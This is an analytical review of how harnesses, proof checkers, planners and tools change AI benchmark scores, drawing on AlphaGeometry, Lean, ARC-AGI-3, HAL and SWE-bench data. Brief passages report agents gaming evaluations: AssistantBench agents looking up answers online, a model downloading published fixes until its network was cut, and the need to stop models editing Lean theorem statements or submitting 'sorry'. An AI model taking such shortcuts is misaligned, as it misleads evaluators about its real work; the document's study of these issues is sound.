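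Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it combines a deduction engine with a small language model. The engine applies a fixed set of rules about angles, lengths and lines to the known facts about a diagram, adds the results to those facts, and repeats until it reaches the theorem or finds nothing new.

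The engine cannot add to the diagram, though, and many proofs need an extra point. For example, one way to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles is to mark the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. When the engine can deduce nothing more, the language model proposes one new point and the engine resumes with the larger diagram. This repeats until the proof is complete or the loop reaches its limit. The model learned to propose points from 100 million theorems and proofs, which the researchers generated by running the engine on random diagrams.

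Trinh and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on 30 olympiad problems. GPT-4 solved none without the engine, even after several rounds of revising its proofs. The engine solved 14 without a model, 15 when GPT-4 proposed the points, and 25 when the specially trained model did. These results suggest that the gain comes from combining the engine with a model trained specifically for this job.

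The claim about training did not hold up. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed the neural network and used ordinary code to choose the points, along with a faster engine of their own.

| What chooses the extra points | Solved with the 2024 engine (of 30) | Solved with the faster 2025 engine (of 30) |
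|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | not tested |
| Random choice | not tested | 25 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 28 |
| Model trained for the job | 25 | not tested |

The new engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, so the program could try thousands of extended diagrams for each problem. With that many attempts, random points did as well as the trained model. The hand-written rules did better by favouring points that look significant, such as a point where the program calculates that three lines meet. Trinh's comparison used different rules and ran them on the slower engine.

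The most informative figure missing from the table is the last one, for the trained model's suggestions in the faster engine. The closest evidence comes from AlphaGeometry2. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, its developers rebuilt the engine for speed and extended the language it uses to represent problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the new engine alone solved 16 of 50 olympiad problems and the full system solved 42, including all of the original 30. So the trained models added a great deal to the engine, but it's unclear how much they would add to the engine plus a good search that takes little compute.

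Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that are harder on average. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 43% of them, random points 50% and the hand-written rules 64%. This comparison favours the newer system, because AlphaGeometry still used its slow engine and ran a narrower search than in the original paper.

The engine also limits what any source of suggestions can achieve. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve need advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. Adding extra points could make up for this in theory, but the proofs would be longer and the search much larger.

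Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong, which reduces its score to 24. One line assumes that three points lie on a straight line, which nothing earlier in the proof establishes. In principle, proofs from AlphaGeometry's deduction engine are easy to trust, because every line follows from a rule. The mistake probably comes from the engine's code, since the language model writes no deductions. Duan's group had an olympiad gold medallist check its own proofs by hand.

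These scores leave out the work of translating a problem into the engine's language. About a quarter of the geometry problems that Trinh and colleagues considered could not be translated. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate problems for their larger test, but fewer than 20% of the translations passed an automatic check, and people corrected the rest. A company that builds a product on an exact engine faces the same work, and a stronger general model might help more with translation than with choosing points.

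### A proof checker in a loop

Unlike a geometry engine, a proof checker has to be given the proof, but it covers far more of mathematics. The best-known proof checker is Lean, a programming language for writing both theorems and proofs.

Suppose the theorem says that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for whole numbers *a* and *b*, on the condition that *b* is no larger than *a*. The condition is necessary because Lean's subtraction for whole numbers stops at zero. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5, not 3. The harness gives the model this statement, with the condition labelled `h`, and asks for a proof.

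1. The model recalls that Lean's library already contains this fact under the name `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, and it submits that name as the whole proof.
2. Lean looks up the entry and finds that it has a condition of its own. The entry proves the equation only for someone who supplies a proof that the second number is no larger than the first.
3. Lean compares what the submission proves, "if *b* is no larger than *a*, then a − b + b = a", with what the theorem requires, which is the equation itself. They don't match, so Lean rejects the proof. Its error message gives the line, the statement that the line proves, and the statement it needed.
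4. The harness adds the message to the model's input and calls the model again.
5. The model now knows that the missing piece is a proof of the condition, which it already has under the label `h`. It submits `Nat.sub_add_cancel h`.
6. Lean finds that the statements match. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof again using only Lean's basic rules. The harness sees no errors and accepts the proof.

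Lean's error message shows where the proof failed and what would repair it, which a plain rejection would not. In a long proof, Lean also lists the claims still unproved, so the model can work through them one at a time. Lean accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so by the earlier calculation, more attempts can only help.

But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If a person translating the theorem forgets the condition on *b*, the statement becomes false and the model will fail however many times it tries. A mistranslation can also make a hard theorem trivial, and then Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong thing. For the same reason, the harness has to stop the model from editing the statement. It also has to reject any proof that contains `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean allows, with a warning, for unfinished parts.

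When a model is paired with Lean, it is fairly clear what each contributes. Lean's automatic methods would prove this small example, but on a hard theorem the model has to supply the proof. Without Lean, the model may still write a correct proof, but a reader has to check it. Lean's contribution is therefore partly a higher score and partly checking that people no longer have to do.

### A model that checks its own proofs

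In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs of olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, and together with AlphaGeometry2 it reached silver-medal standard. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe such proofs as verbose and hard for most mathematicians to read. They had models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without web search, code or any other tools, and used only the model itself to check them.

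The harness first prompts the model for a rigorous solution, then prompts it to improve that solution. A separate prompt instructs the model to act as a strict examiner, checking the solution step by step without correcting it and classifying each problem as either an error that breaks the argument or a gap in the justification. An optional step removes mistaken objections from this report, and the model revises the solution to address the rest. The cycle repeats until the solution passes five examinations in a row or the harness stops without an accepted solution. The whole procedure can run many times on one problem.

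The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83%. As a baseline, Huang and Yang used an evaluation by MathArena, an independent testing group, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose its best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

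The baseline is demanding because 32 attempts use a lot of computing, but the two budgets were not equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them on the first attempt without finishing. The second request let it continue, which choosing among 32 unfinished solutions cannot do, so part of the gain probably comes from letting the model work longer on the same solution.

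The five examinations should help too. If each one misses a certain flaw one time in five, and the five are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model does each one. Huang and Yang report from experience that their examiner rarely misses a serious error and often objects to harmless ones, but they did not measure either rate.

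A second test makes luck and selection less likely explanations. MathArena ran the published pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models got worse when they reviewed their own answers to school maths problems. The 2025 models were much stronger, and a written proof, reviewed line by line, gives the examiner more to check than a short answer does. Here the gain comes from the model and the extra computing that the loop organises. The proof is still less certain than one checked in Lean, because no independent program has confirmed it.

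General models went much further in the following year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and credited the model with help on long-standing open problems. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis later that year. FrontierMath usually lets the model run Python, so its score is for a model with one general-purpose tool and no field-specific engine. Its problems also have definite answers that a script can check, whereas an olympiad proof needs a grader. We can't tell from the score whether Astra would have matched Huang and Yang's pipeline on written proofs, or what the same pipeline would add to Astra.

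### A planner that hardly needs the model

Ordinary code can also plan moves well in a game with known rules. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, used a version of Battleship in which the player has 40 shots to find 14 squares of hidden ships and can ask up to 15 questions about the board. One observation in ten is wrong. They built the player in four layers.

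The first layer keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships that fit the evidence so far and fires at the square that seems most likely to hold one. The second simulates each possible shot or question and favours those that should narrow the possibilities most. The third tracks how accurate the player's predictions are and switches to one of several preset tactics when they go badly. Only the fourth layer uses a language model, a small one called gemma4:e4b, which can write the change of tactics when the third layer detects poor predictions. Jung and Son also had language models play alone for comparison.

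| Player | Turns that call a model | Games won (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0 |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 16 |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 42 |
| First layer | 0% | 27 |
| First two layers | 0% | 40 |
| First three layers | 0% | 30 |
| All four layers | 4.3% | 29 |

The planning layer raised the win rate from 50.0% to 74.1% without calling a model. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap slightly, since one ends at 62.9% and the other starts at 61.1%, although Jung and Son say they don't. A difference of 13 games in 54 is still fairly unlikely to be due to chance.

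The drop after the second layer is harder to interpret because the third layer also changed the policy on questions, and the player asked about 8 per game instead of 12. Jung and Son think questions help to finish off close games, so the drop may have little to do with tracking predictions. On individual boards the change of tactics helped a lot or hurt a lot, and the effects cancelled out.

The wins came from the fixed program, and the language model made no measurable difference to their number. This is less surprising given that Battleship has exact rules and a small board, which allowed Jung and Son to write code that estimates where the ships are. They accept that the game suits this approach unusually well. They tried only one small model in the fourth layer, and a stronger one might have contributed more.

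Without any help, gpt-5-mini, a mid-sized reasoning model from 2025, won slightly more games than the best program. It needed a model call on every turn, so the program is far cheaper to run, but someone had to write the program. A person who already has a capable model and plays few games has little reason to write one.

Dividing the work differently may make better use of the model. In the earlier study that introduced this game, Llama-4-Scout wrote questions as short programs, and exact code estimated how informative each one would be. That system scored 0.764 on F1, a measure of shooting accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. In Jung and Son's version of the game, their four layers scored 0.557 and Llama-4-Scout alone scored 0.353. The boards differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model that plays badly alone can still be good at proposing questions, as the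 trained model in AlphaGeometry was good at proposing points.

### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points with the choice of harness, although the harness adds no knowledge of the games. The harness adapted to OpenAI's models preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, while the standard one passes on only Astra's notes. ARC Prize ran both at several reasoning settings.

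| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on the setting in the standard harness but hardly changes in the adapted one. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out again from its notes, and it does this better when it can think for longer. On the games solved with both harnesses, the adapted one also used 49% fewer tokens.

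GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, narrowed the gap between the two harnesses. Faisal reports that it scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapted one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%, so the ranking of the strongest models depends on the harness. Because adapted scores can't exceed 100%, the gap will shrink as standard scores improve, even if the harness remains just as useful.

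The same effect appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores were well below the maximum. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

These gains are due more to the model than to the software, because the harness preserves the model's own reasoning, some of which the standard set-up discards. The adapted score is therefore a better guide to what a customer could get from the model, but the standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies because they all use the same interface.

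ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code. Astra wrote its own exact programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for fights and one to predict the guards' patrols. Another script compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Because the games are deterministic, an error in a program's rules soon produces a wrong prediction, so Astra could correct its programs much as a Lean user corrects a proof.

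ARC Prize treats the results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no way to run code. Even so, nobody had to write a maze solver in advance. Human programmers wrote Jung and Son's planner, but for games like these a strong model can now write the equivalent during play, and the harness only has to provide a place to run it. According to Faisal, a similar approach won first place among the papers in the 2026 ARC Prize. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model the complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

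### Robot arms

Exact programs can also supply a skill that the model lacks. In *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a robot follows written instructions to move household objects, for example to place a flower pot next to a bottle opener or a spool between a whistle and a roll of tape. The robot is the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Most of the tests run in a simulator that copies a real table and arm.

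Hickok gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the same camera images in three harnesses and tested each on the same 60 episodes.

| Set-up | Episodes solved (of 60) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol commanding the arm's movements directly | 21 |
| Sol writing code that calls vision and arm-movement programs | 40 |
| The same, with a trained grasping policy added | 51 |
| The grasping policy alone | 32 |

In the first set-up, Sol had to choose each movement from the images, and it put objects in a bin in only 1 of 24 episodes. In the second, it wrote Python. One program outlined the named object in the image, another worked out where the object was, and a third calculated the joint angles that would bring the gripper there. The third does an exact calculation, but the first relies on a neural network. The grasping policy, Galaxea 0.5, is also a neural network. It turns camera images and an instruction directly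 into arm movements, and Hickok had trained it further on 3,629 simulated demonstrations.

Galaxea, the policy, is good at picking things up, while Sol, the language model, is better at working out where they should go. Galaxea alone and the combination of the two each solved 93% of the 30 easy episodes, but on the 30 hard ones Galaxea solved 13% and the combination 77%. Across the full benchmark, when the arm had to turn an object to fit it into a tight space, the best of nine trained policies succeeded 17% of the time and the combination 75%. The combination cost $14.68 for the 60 episodes, compared with $18.44 for Sol writing code without the policy.

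The combination's advantage is somewhat larger on the 60 episodes than on the full set. Hickok chose the hard ones because the nine trained policies, including Galaxea, did worst on them. On all 916 episodes, the combination scored 83.2 and Galaxea 60.8, a lead of 22 points instead of 32. The lead was smaller still on a physical arm, where the combination solved 29 of 45 episodes and Galaxea 24, a difference that could be chance.

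Hickok concludes that the harness matters more than the model. Sol's scores varied by 50 points across three harnesses, but the lowest came from a set-up that makes it steer the arm by eye, and the highest came from one that includes a second neural network trained for this benchmark. With the best harness, scores varied by 30 points across language models. Sol solved 85% of the episodes, Gemini 4 Argon 77%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 65% and MiMo v2.6 Pro 55%. MiMo's result is barely above the 53% that Galaxea achieved without any language model, so a combined system can score little higher than its stronger component does alone. The weaker DeepSeek model gained the most from the grasping policy, rising from 30% to 65%, while Argon rose from 65% to 77%.

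The task is fairly easy to check while it is in progress. After a grasp, the language model can check the camera image and, if the object is still on the table, try again or take over. This takes time, but the benchmark mostly leaves out the delay because it pauses the simulator while the model computes. On the real arm, the median run lasted 197 seconds with the combination and 38 seconds with Galaxea alone. The difference might not matter for tidying a table, but the combination would be too slow to work beside a moving conveyor belt.

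### Where checking is slow or impossible

Only a laboratory experiment can show whether a newly designed protein binds to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported in November that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the proteins bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

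Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the 11% is a result for the whole pipeline. To separate the contributions, the company would have to test some of GPT-6.2's designs without that selection, and test designs made entirely by the specialised models on the same five targets. Each test would need its own laboratory work, which would make the experiment far more expensive than switching off a geometry engine. The selection step is a predictor, not an exact program, so it can reject designs that would have worked.

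Some tasks have no right answer to test against. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (Raj, 2026) describes a system that helps professors supervise graduate students, partly by estimating which students are at risk of falling behind. A fixed formula computes the risk from six measures, such as attendance and late submissions, and the language model only explains the result. Ten people compared the system, built on the small GPT-4o-mini, with a plain GPT-5 chatbot. They gave the system an average of 4.08 on a five-point scale and the chatbot 1.23.

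This is weak evidence that the software makes the model's judgments better. Raj designed the scoring around what the harness provides, such as visible reasons and a consistent process, so that a larger model could not score higher by writing better prose. The raters could see whether the system showed its reasons, but they had no record of which students later fell behind. The formula gives two students with identical records the same score, and a university may well want that. But Raj set the weights by judgment and did not test how much the scores depend on them, so the formula may be consistently wrong about the same kind of student.

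## What public leaderboards show across many models

Controlled experiments are expensive, so most cover only a few models. Public leaderboards cover many more, and some list the same model in two or more harnesses, so anyone can compare the scores without paying for a run. But these comparisons are observational. People chose which models to run in which harness, how long to let them reason and which results to submit, and any of these choices can produce a difference that looks like a harness effect.

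### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The main source is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team based at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 and covered programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The team runs every harness on the same infrastructure, grades the results the same way, and logs every model call and its cost. HAL scores are therefore easier to compare with each other than scores from company announcements are.

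Most of the harnesses are specific to one benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts for reproducing the results of published research. Kapoor and colleagues also built a general-purpose harness, HAL Generalist, which has the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. With the same model, CORE-Agent beat HAL Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons, and SWE-agent beat it on software repairs in 11 of 12. HAL Generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

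To show how much a harness can affect cost, the paper compares two web-browsing runs whose accuracy differed by only two points. GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577. Because the runs also used different models, the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) now holds 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. The newest models in its tables date from November 2025, so analyses of HAL describe models about a year old.

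### Cost, accuracy and a regression

Using HAL's results for 18 models, Gundlach and colleagues plotted each run's cost against its accuracy, converted to a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of tasks solved. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, which makes sense if the last few tasks are the hardest. But on a 45-task benchmark, a rise from two solved tasks to four counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, and many HAL scores are that low.

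For each harness, they drew a frontier through the runs with the best accuracy for their cost. The hundredfold cost differences are gaps between a benchmark-specific harness's frontier and the general-purpose harness's frontier at the same accuracy. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold gap equals roughly two years of progress. However, the runs on the two frontiers may use different models, so the gap need not equal the saving for any one model. HAL's costs also leave out discounts for text that is sent again, which exaggerates some of the gaps.

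Moving a single model between harnesses gave mixed results. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, the benchmark's own harness made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark of general questions, the better harness depended on the model. HAL's page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists a score of 71% at a cost of $180 in HAL Generalist, and 31% at $535 in Open Deep Research, the harness that HAL chose for GAIA. Claude Opus 4 scored higher in Open Deep Research, with 58% compared with 30% in HAL Generalist, according to the *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard.

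The claim that harnesses explain more of the variation than models comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts each run's score from its other properties:

logit(score) = *a* + *b* × log(price) + benchmark effect + error

The benchmark effect is a separate adjustment for each benchmark. Most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so without this adjustment a harness tested on easy tasks would look better than it is. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Gundlach and colleagues then added either an effect for each model or an effect for each harness, and the harness effects explained more of the remaining variation. When they included both, the order in which they added them made little difference.

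This result is about accuracy at a given price, not accuracy alone. Price depends heavily on the model, since input text for Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The regression therefore probably attributes some of the difference between models to price. The regression also gives each harness one fixed effect, although the GAIA results show that the same harness can help one model and hurt another.

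Gundlach and colleagues call their study a first pass and say that Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance. They warn that benchmark-specific harnesses may be overfitted, or fitted so closely to the test tasks that they work less well on others. The data also can't show which part of a harness produced a gain.

They also checked whether models keep their rank when the harness changes. Models mostly did on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance. The ranking on CORE-Bench Hard partly reversed between CORE-Agent and Claude Code, but only four models ran in both, and most of the reversal came from Claude Opus 4.1.

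### Sixty-four pairs of scores

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 pairs of scores, each from the same model on the same benchmark in two different harnesses. Most came from HAL, and the rest from ARC Prize and the public records of SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark. The median gap was 15.6 points, and 70% of pairs differed by at least 10 points. The largest gap was 48 points, for OpenAI's small o4-mini model, which solved 6% of a short version of SWE-bench Verified in HAL Generalist and 54% in SWE-agent.

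Luck explains only a little of this. In Liu and Han's experiment, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks. At that rate, two runs of the same harness on 50 tasks would typically differ by about 3 points. The choice of pairs matters more, because for the entries from SWE-bench's records, Donahue paired each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest-scoring one, which makes the gap as large as the data allow.

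The weakness of HAL Generalist matters even more. On the short version of SWE-bench Verified, where HAL Generalist was the comparison harness, the median gap was 31 points. On the full benchmark, where the pairs came from submitted systems, the median gap was 10 points, even though Donahue had picked the extremes. Liu and Han's minimal harness did about as well as Claude Code on tasks from the same benchmark. The large gap on the short version is therefore evidence that HAL Generalist is bad at repairing software, not that simple harnesses must be.

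In another comparison, a benchmark-specific harness beat a generic one in 34 of 36 pairs, but that count depends on how Donahue grouped the harnesses. Donahue counted Open Deep Research as generic, although HAL uses it as the specific harness for GAIA, where it lost badly with several models. Donahue also counted Claude Code, a general coding product, as specific. HAL's tables also contain more than two exceptions. On *TAU-bench Airline*, which simulates customer service for an airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% in HAL Generalist and 44% in the benchmark's own harness, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 50% respectively.

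Donahue also found that expensive harnesses gained little more than cheap ones. This seems right, but the post presents HAL's total costs for a whole benchmark, up to about $1,600, as costs per task.

### Claude on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In December 2025 the HAL team reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had run the benchmark in Claude Code and got much better results than they had.

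| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

The CORE-Agent column gives the better of two reasoning settings. Donahue used the lower score for both Sonnet models, left out Opus 4.1, and concluded that Claude Code always scores 18 to 36 points higher. With Opus 4.1 included, Claude Code scores higher with three of the four models. It solved four fewer of the 45 tasks with Opus 4.1, which could be chance because these are single runs, but its 16-task gain with Opus 4.5 almost certainly isn't. Claude Code was also cheaper with Opus 4.5, at $87 compared with $169.

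The HAL team later raised the Claude Code score for Opus 4.5 from 78% to 95%, after Carlini found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, for example because of tiny rounding differences. The team checked that run by hand, accepted its answers on eight affected tasks, and dropped a task whose data is no longer online. No other run on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, including the CORE-Agent run, has a manual score, so the fair comparison is between the automatic scores, 78% for Claude Code and 42% for CORE-Agent.

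Regrading could also raise the score of the CORE-Agent run, which solved 19 of 45 tasks. Credit on all eight affected tasks would bring it to 27 of 44, or 61%, still 34 points below Claude Code. The faults had gone unnoticed because, when the team built the benchmark, the best agents solved only about 20% of it and seldom got far enough to expose them.

The HAL team does not know why the gap is so large for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones, which would be consistent with the bitter lesson. Neither idea easily explains why Sonnet 4, which is older than Opus 4.1, also did better in Claude Code.

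### Why a gap is not a share of the work

Donahue concludes that the harness accounts for 30 to 50% of the score on these benchmarks. The post gives no formula, but dividing the gap by the higher score produces numbers of this size. For Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench,

(77.8 − 42.2) / 77.8 = 46%

By the same arithmetic, using Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1 also "accounts for" 46% of the score. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%, exactly what Opus 4.5 scored in CORE-Agent.

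These shares also depend on the baseline used for comparison. Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% in HAL Generalist, according to HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Measured against that harness, Claude Code's share is 57%, and its share and the newer model's add up to 103% of the score. For o4-mini on software repairs, the harness's share would be 89%, leaving 11% for the model, although SWE-agent would solve nothing without a model.

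Like the grids in the controlled experiments, these pairs have no bare-model score to compare with. The gap between two harnesses also can't show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness, because on tasks like these neither can score anything without the other. Donahue also argues that investors undervalue harness companies relative to their share of the score, but that argument fails because it depends on the same percentage.

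### Do the gaps shrink as models improve?

Donahue found no sign that stronger models depend less on their harness. Across 44 pairs, the gap grew by 0.24 points for each additional point on an index of model ability. Across all 64 pairs, it grew by 2.6 points for each year later that a model was released.

These slopes are weak evidence of a growing gap. Donahue reports no uncertainty for them, and weak models can only have small gaps, because a model that solves 11% of tasks in its best harness can't lose more than 11 points in another. The post also says that a model of GPT-5.5's class would gain as much as older ones did, but the data only cover models with index scores up to 46, and the strongest models of that class score around 60.

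Guo and colleagues compiled results from SWE-bench Verified that seem to show the opposite, with the range between public harnesses falling from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.4 for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5". That last row combines two models, though, with the lowest score from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. The lowest entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so it must have used an earlier version than the October one behind other entries. The table below separates the versions and leaves out scores from the makers' private harnesses.

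| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the June 2024 entry | 49.0% (SWE-agent with tools) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 5.6 |
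| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

The range still narrows from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, but less smoothly than in the original figures. The last rows compare only two or three harnesses, which tends to narrow the range. The Opus 4.5 run in mini-SWE-agent used extended reasoning, and with a medium setting it scored 74.4%, which would put it 3.2 points behind OpenHands. The narrowing fits Hu and colleagues' finding that OpenCode's lead on SWE-bench Pro shrank with stronger Qwen models.

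The gaps between harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had not shrunk by mid-2026. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points, and for 14 of the 20 models it was at least 10. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's command-line harness and 80.2% in TongAgents. In both cases the lowest score came from the harness of the model's maker, the reverse of what happened with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Better models also raised scores a great deal. In the Terminus 2 harness, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.2% and its GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

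Terminal-Bench requires five attempts at each task, so luck affects these results less than HAL's. But people choose which results to submit, and they can keep adjusting a harness until it does well on this benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites an automatic procedure that rewrote a harness and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench from 69.7% to 77.0%. Some of a gain like that may carry over to other command-line work, but the leaderboard can't show how much.

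More recent results are harder to interpret because the top entries usually pair each model with its maker's harness. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* ranks GPT-6 Astra in Codex first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, with 87.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with 83.8% and GPT-5.5 in Codex with 83.2%. The gap between Astra and Fable could come from the model, the harness or the reasoning setting, which also differed.

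The page for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* also lists MBABench 2.0, which tests building financial models in spreadsheets. Astra, a current model, passed 15.8% of its 101 tasks in Codex but 7.9% in ChatGPT. The difference is only eight tasks, and the two products may have run the model with different settings. Still, it suggests that the harness matters for the strongest models on work they mostly fail, as it did for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions.

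### Single runs, leaked answers and faulty tests

Of the 49 entries in HAL's CORE-Bench Hard table, 47 come from a single run. The other two are both for DeepSeek R1. For one of them, two runs of the same set-up cost about $35 and $128. That difference is large enough to produce many of the smaller cost differences between harnesses, though it is far less than a 100-fold gap.

Two entries that list the same model may not have used the same version of it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that some services supply compressed versions by default. Two runs from different months can therefore differ in the model as well as the harness.

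One harness distributed with TAU-bench had an unfair advantage because its worked examples included actual test questions. The HAL team discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they then removed the harness's results. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, agents found the answers online instead of doing the task. Liu and Han's model similarly downloaded published fixes before Liu and Han cut off its network access.

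The tests themselves add errors. According to HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A fault that affected every harness equally would lower all the scores but leave the gaps between them roughly right. But AssistantBench told agents to return a blank answer when they were unsure, while the harness told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader marked it wrong. A harness without the conflicting instruction would have scored higher without being any better at research.

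### Publishing the harness with the score

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every published benchmark score for an agent come with a "harness card". The card would describe the computing environment and its limits, the tools, what the harness keeps in the model's input, when it retries, and how it handles logging, output checks and permissions. The paper also proposes that researchers comparing models either run them all in one specified harness or test at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how much each choice changes the scores.

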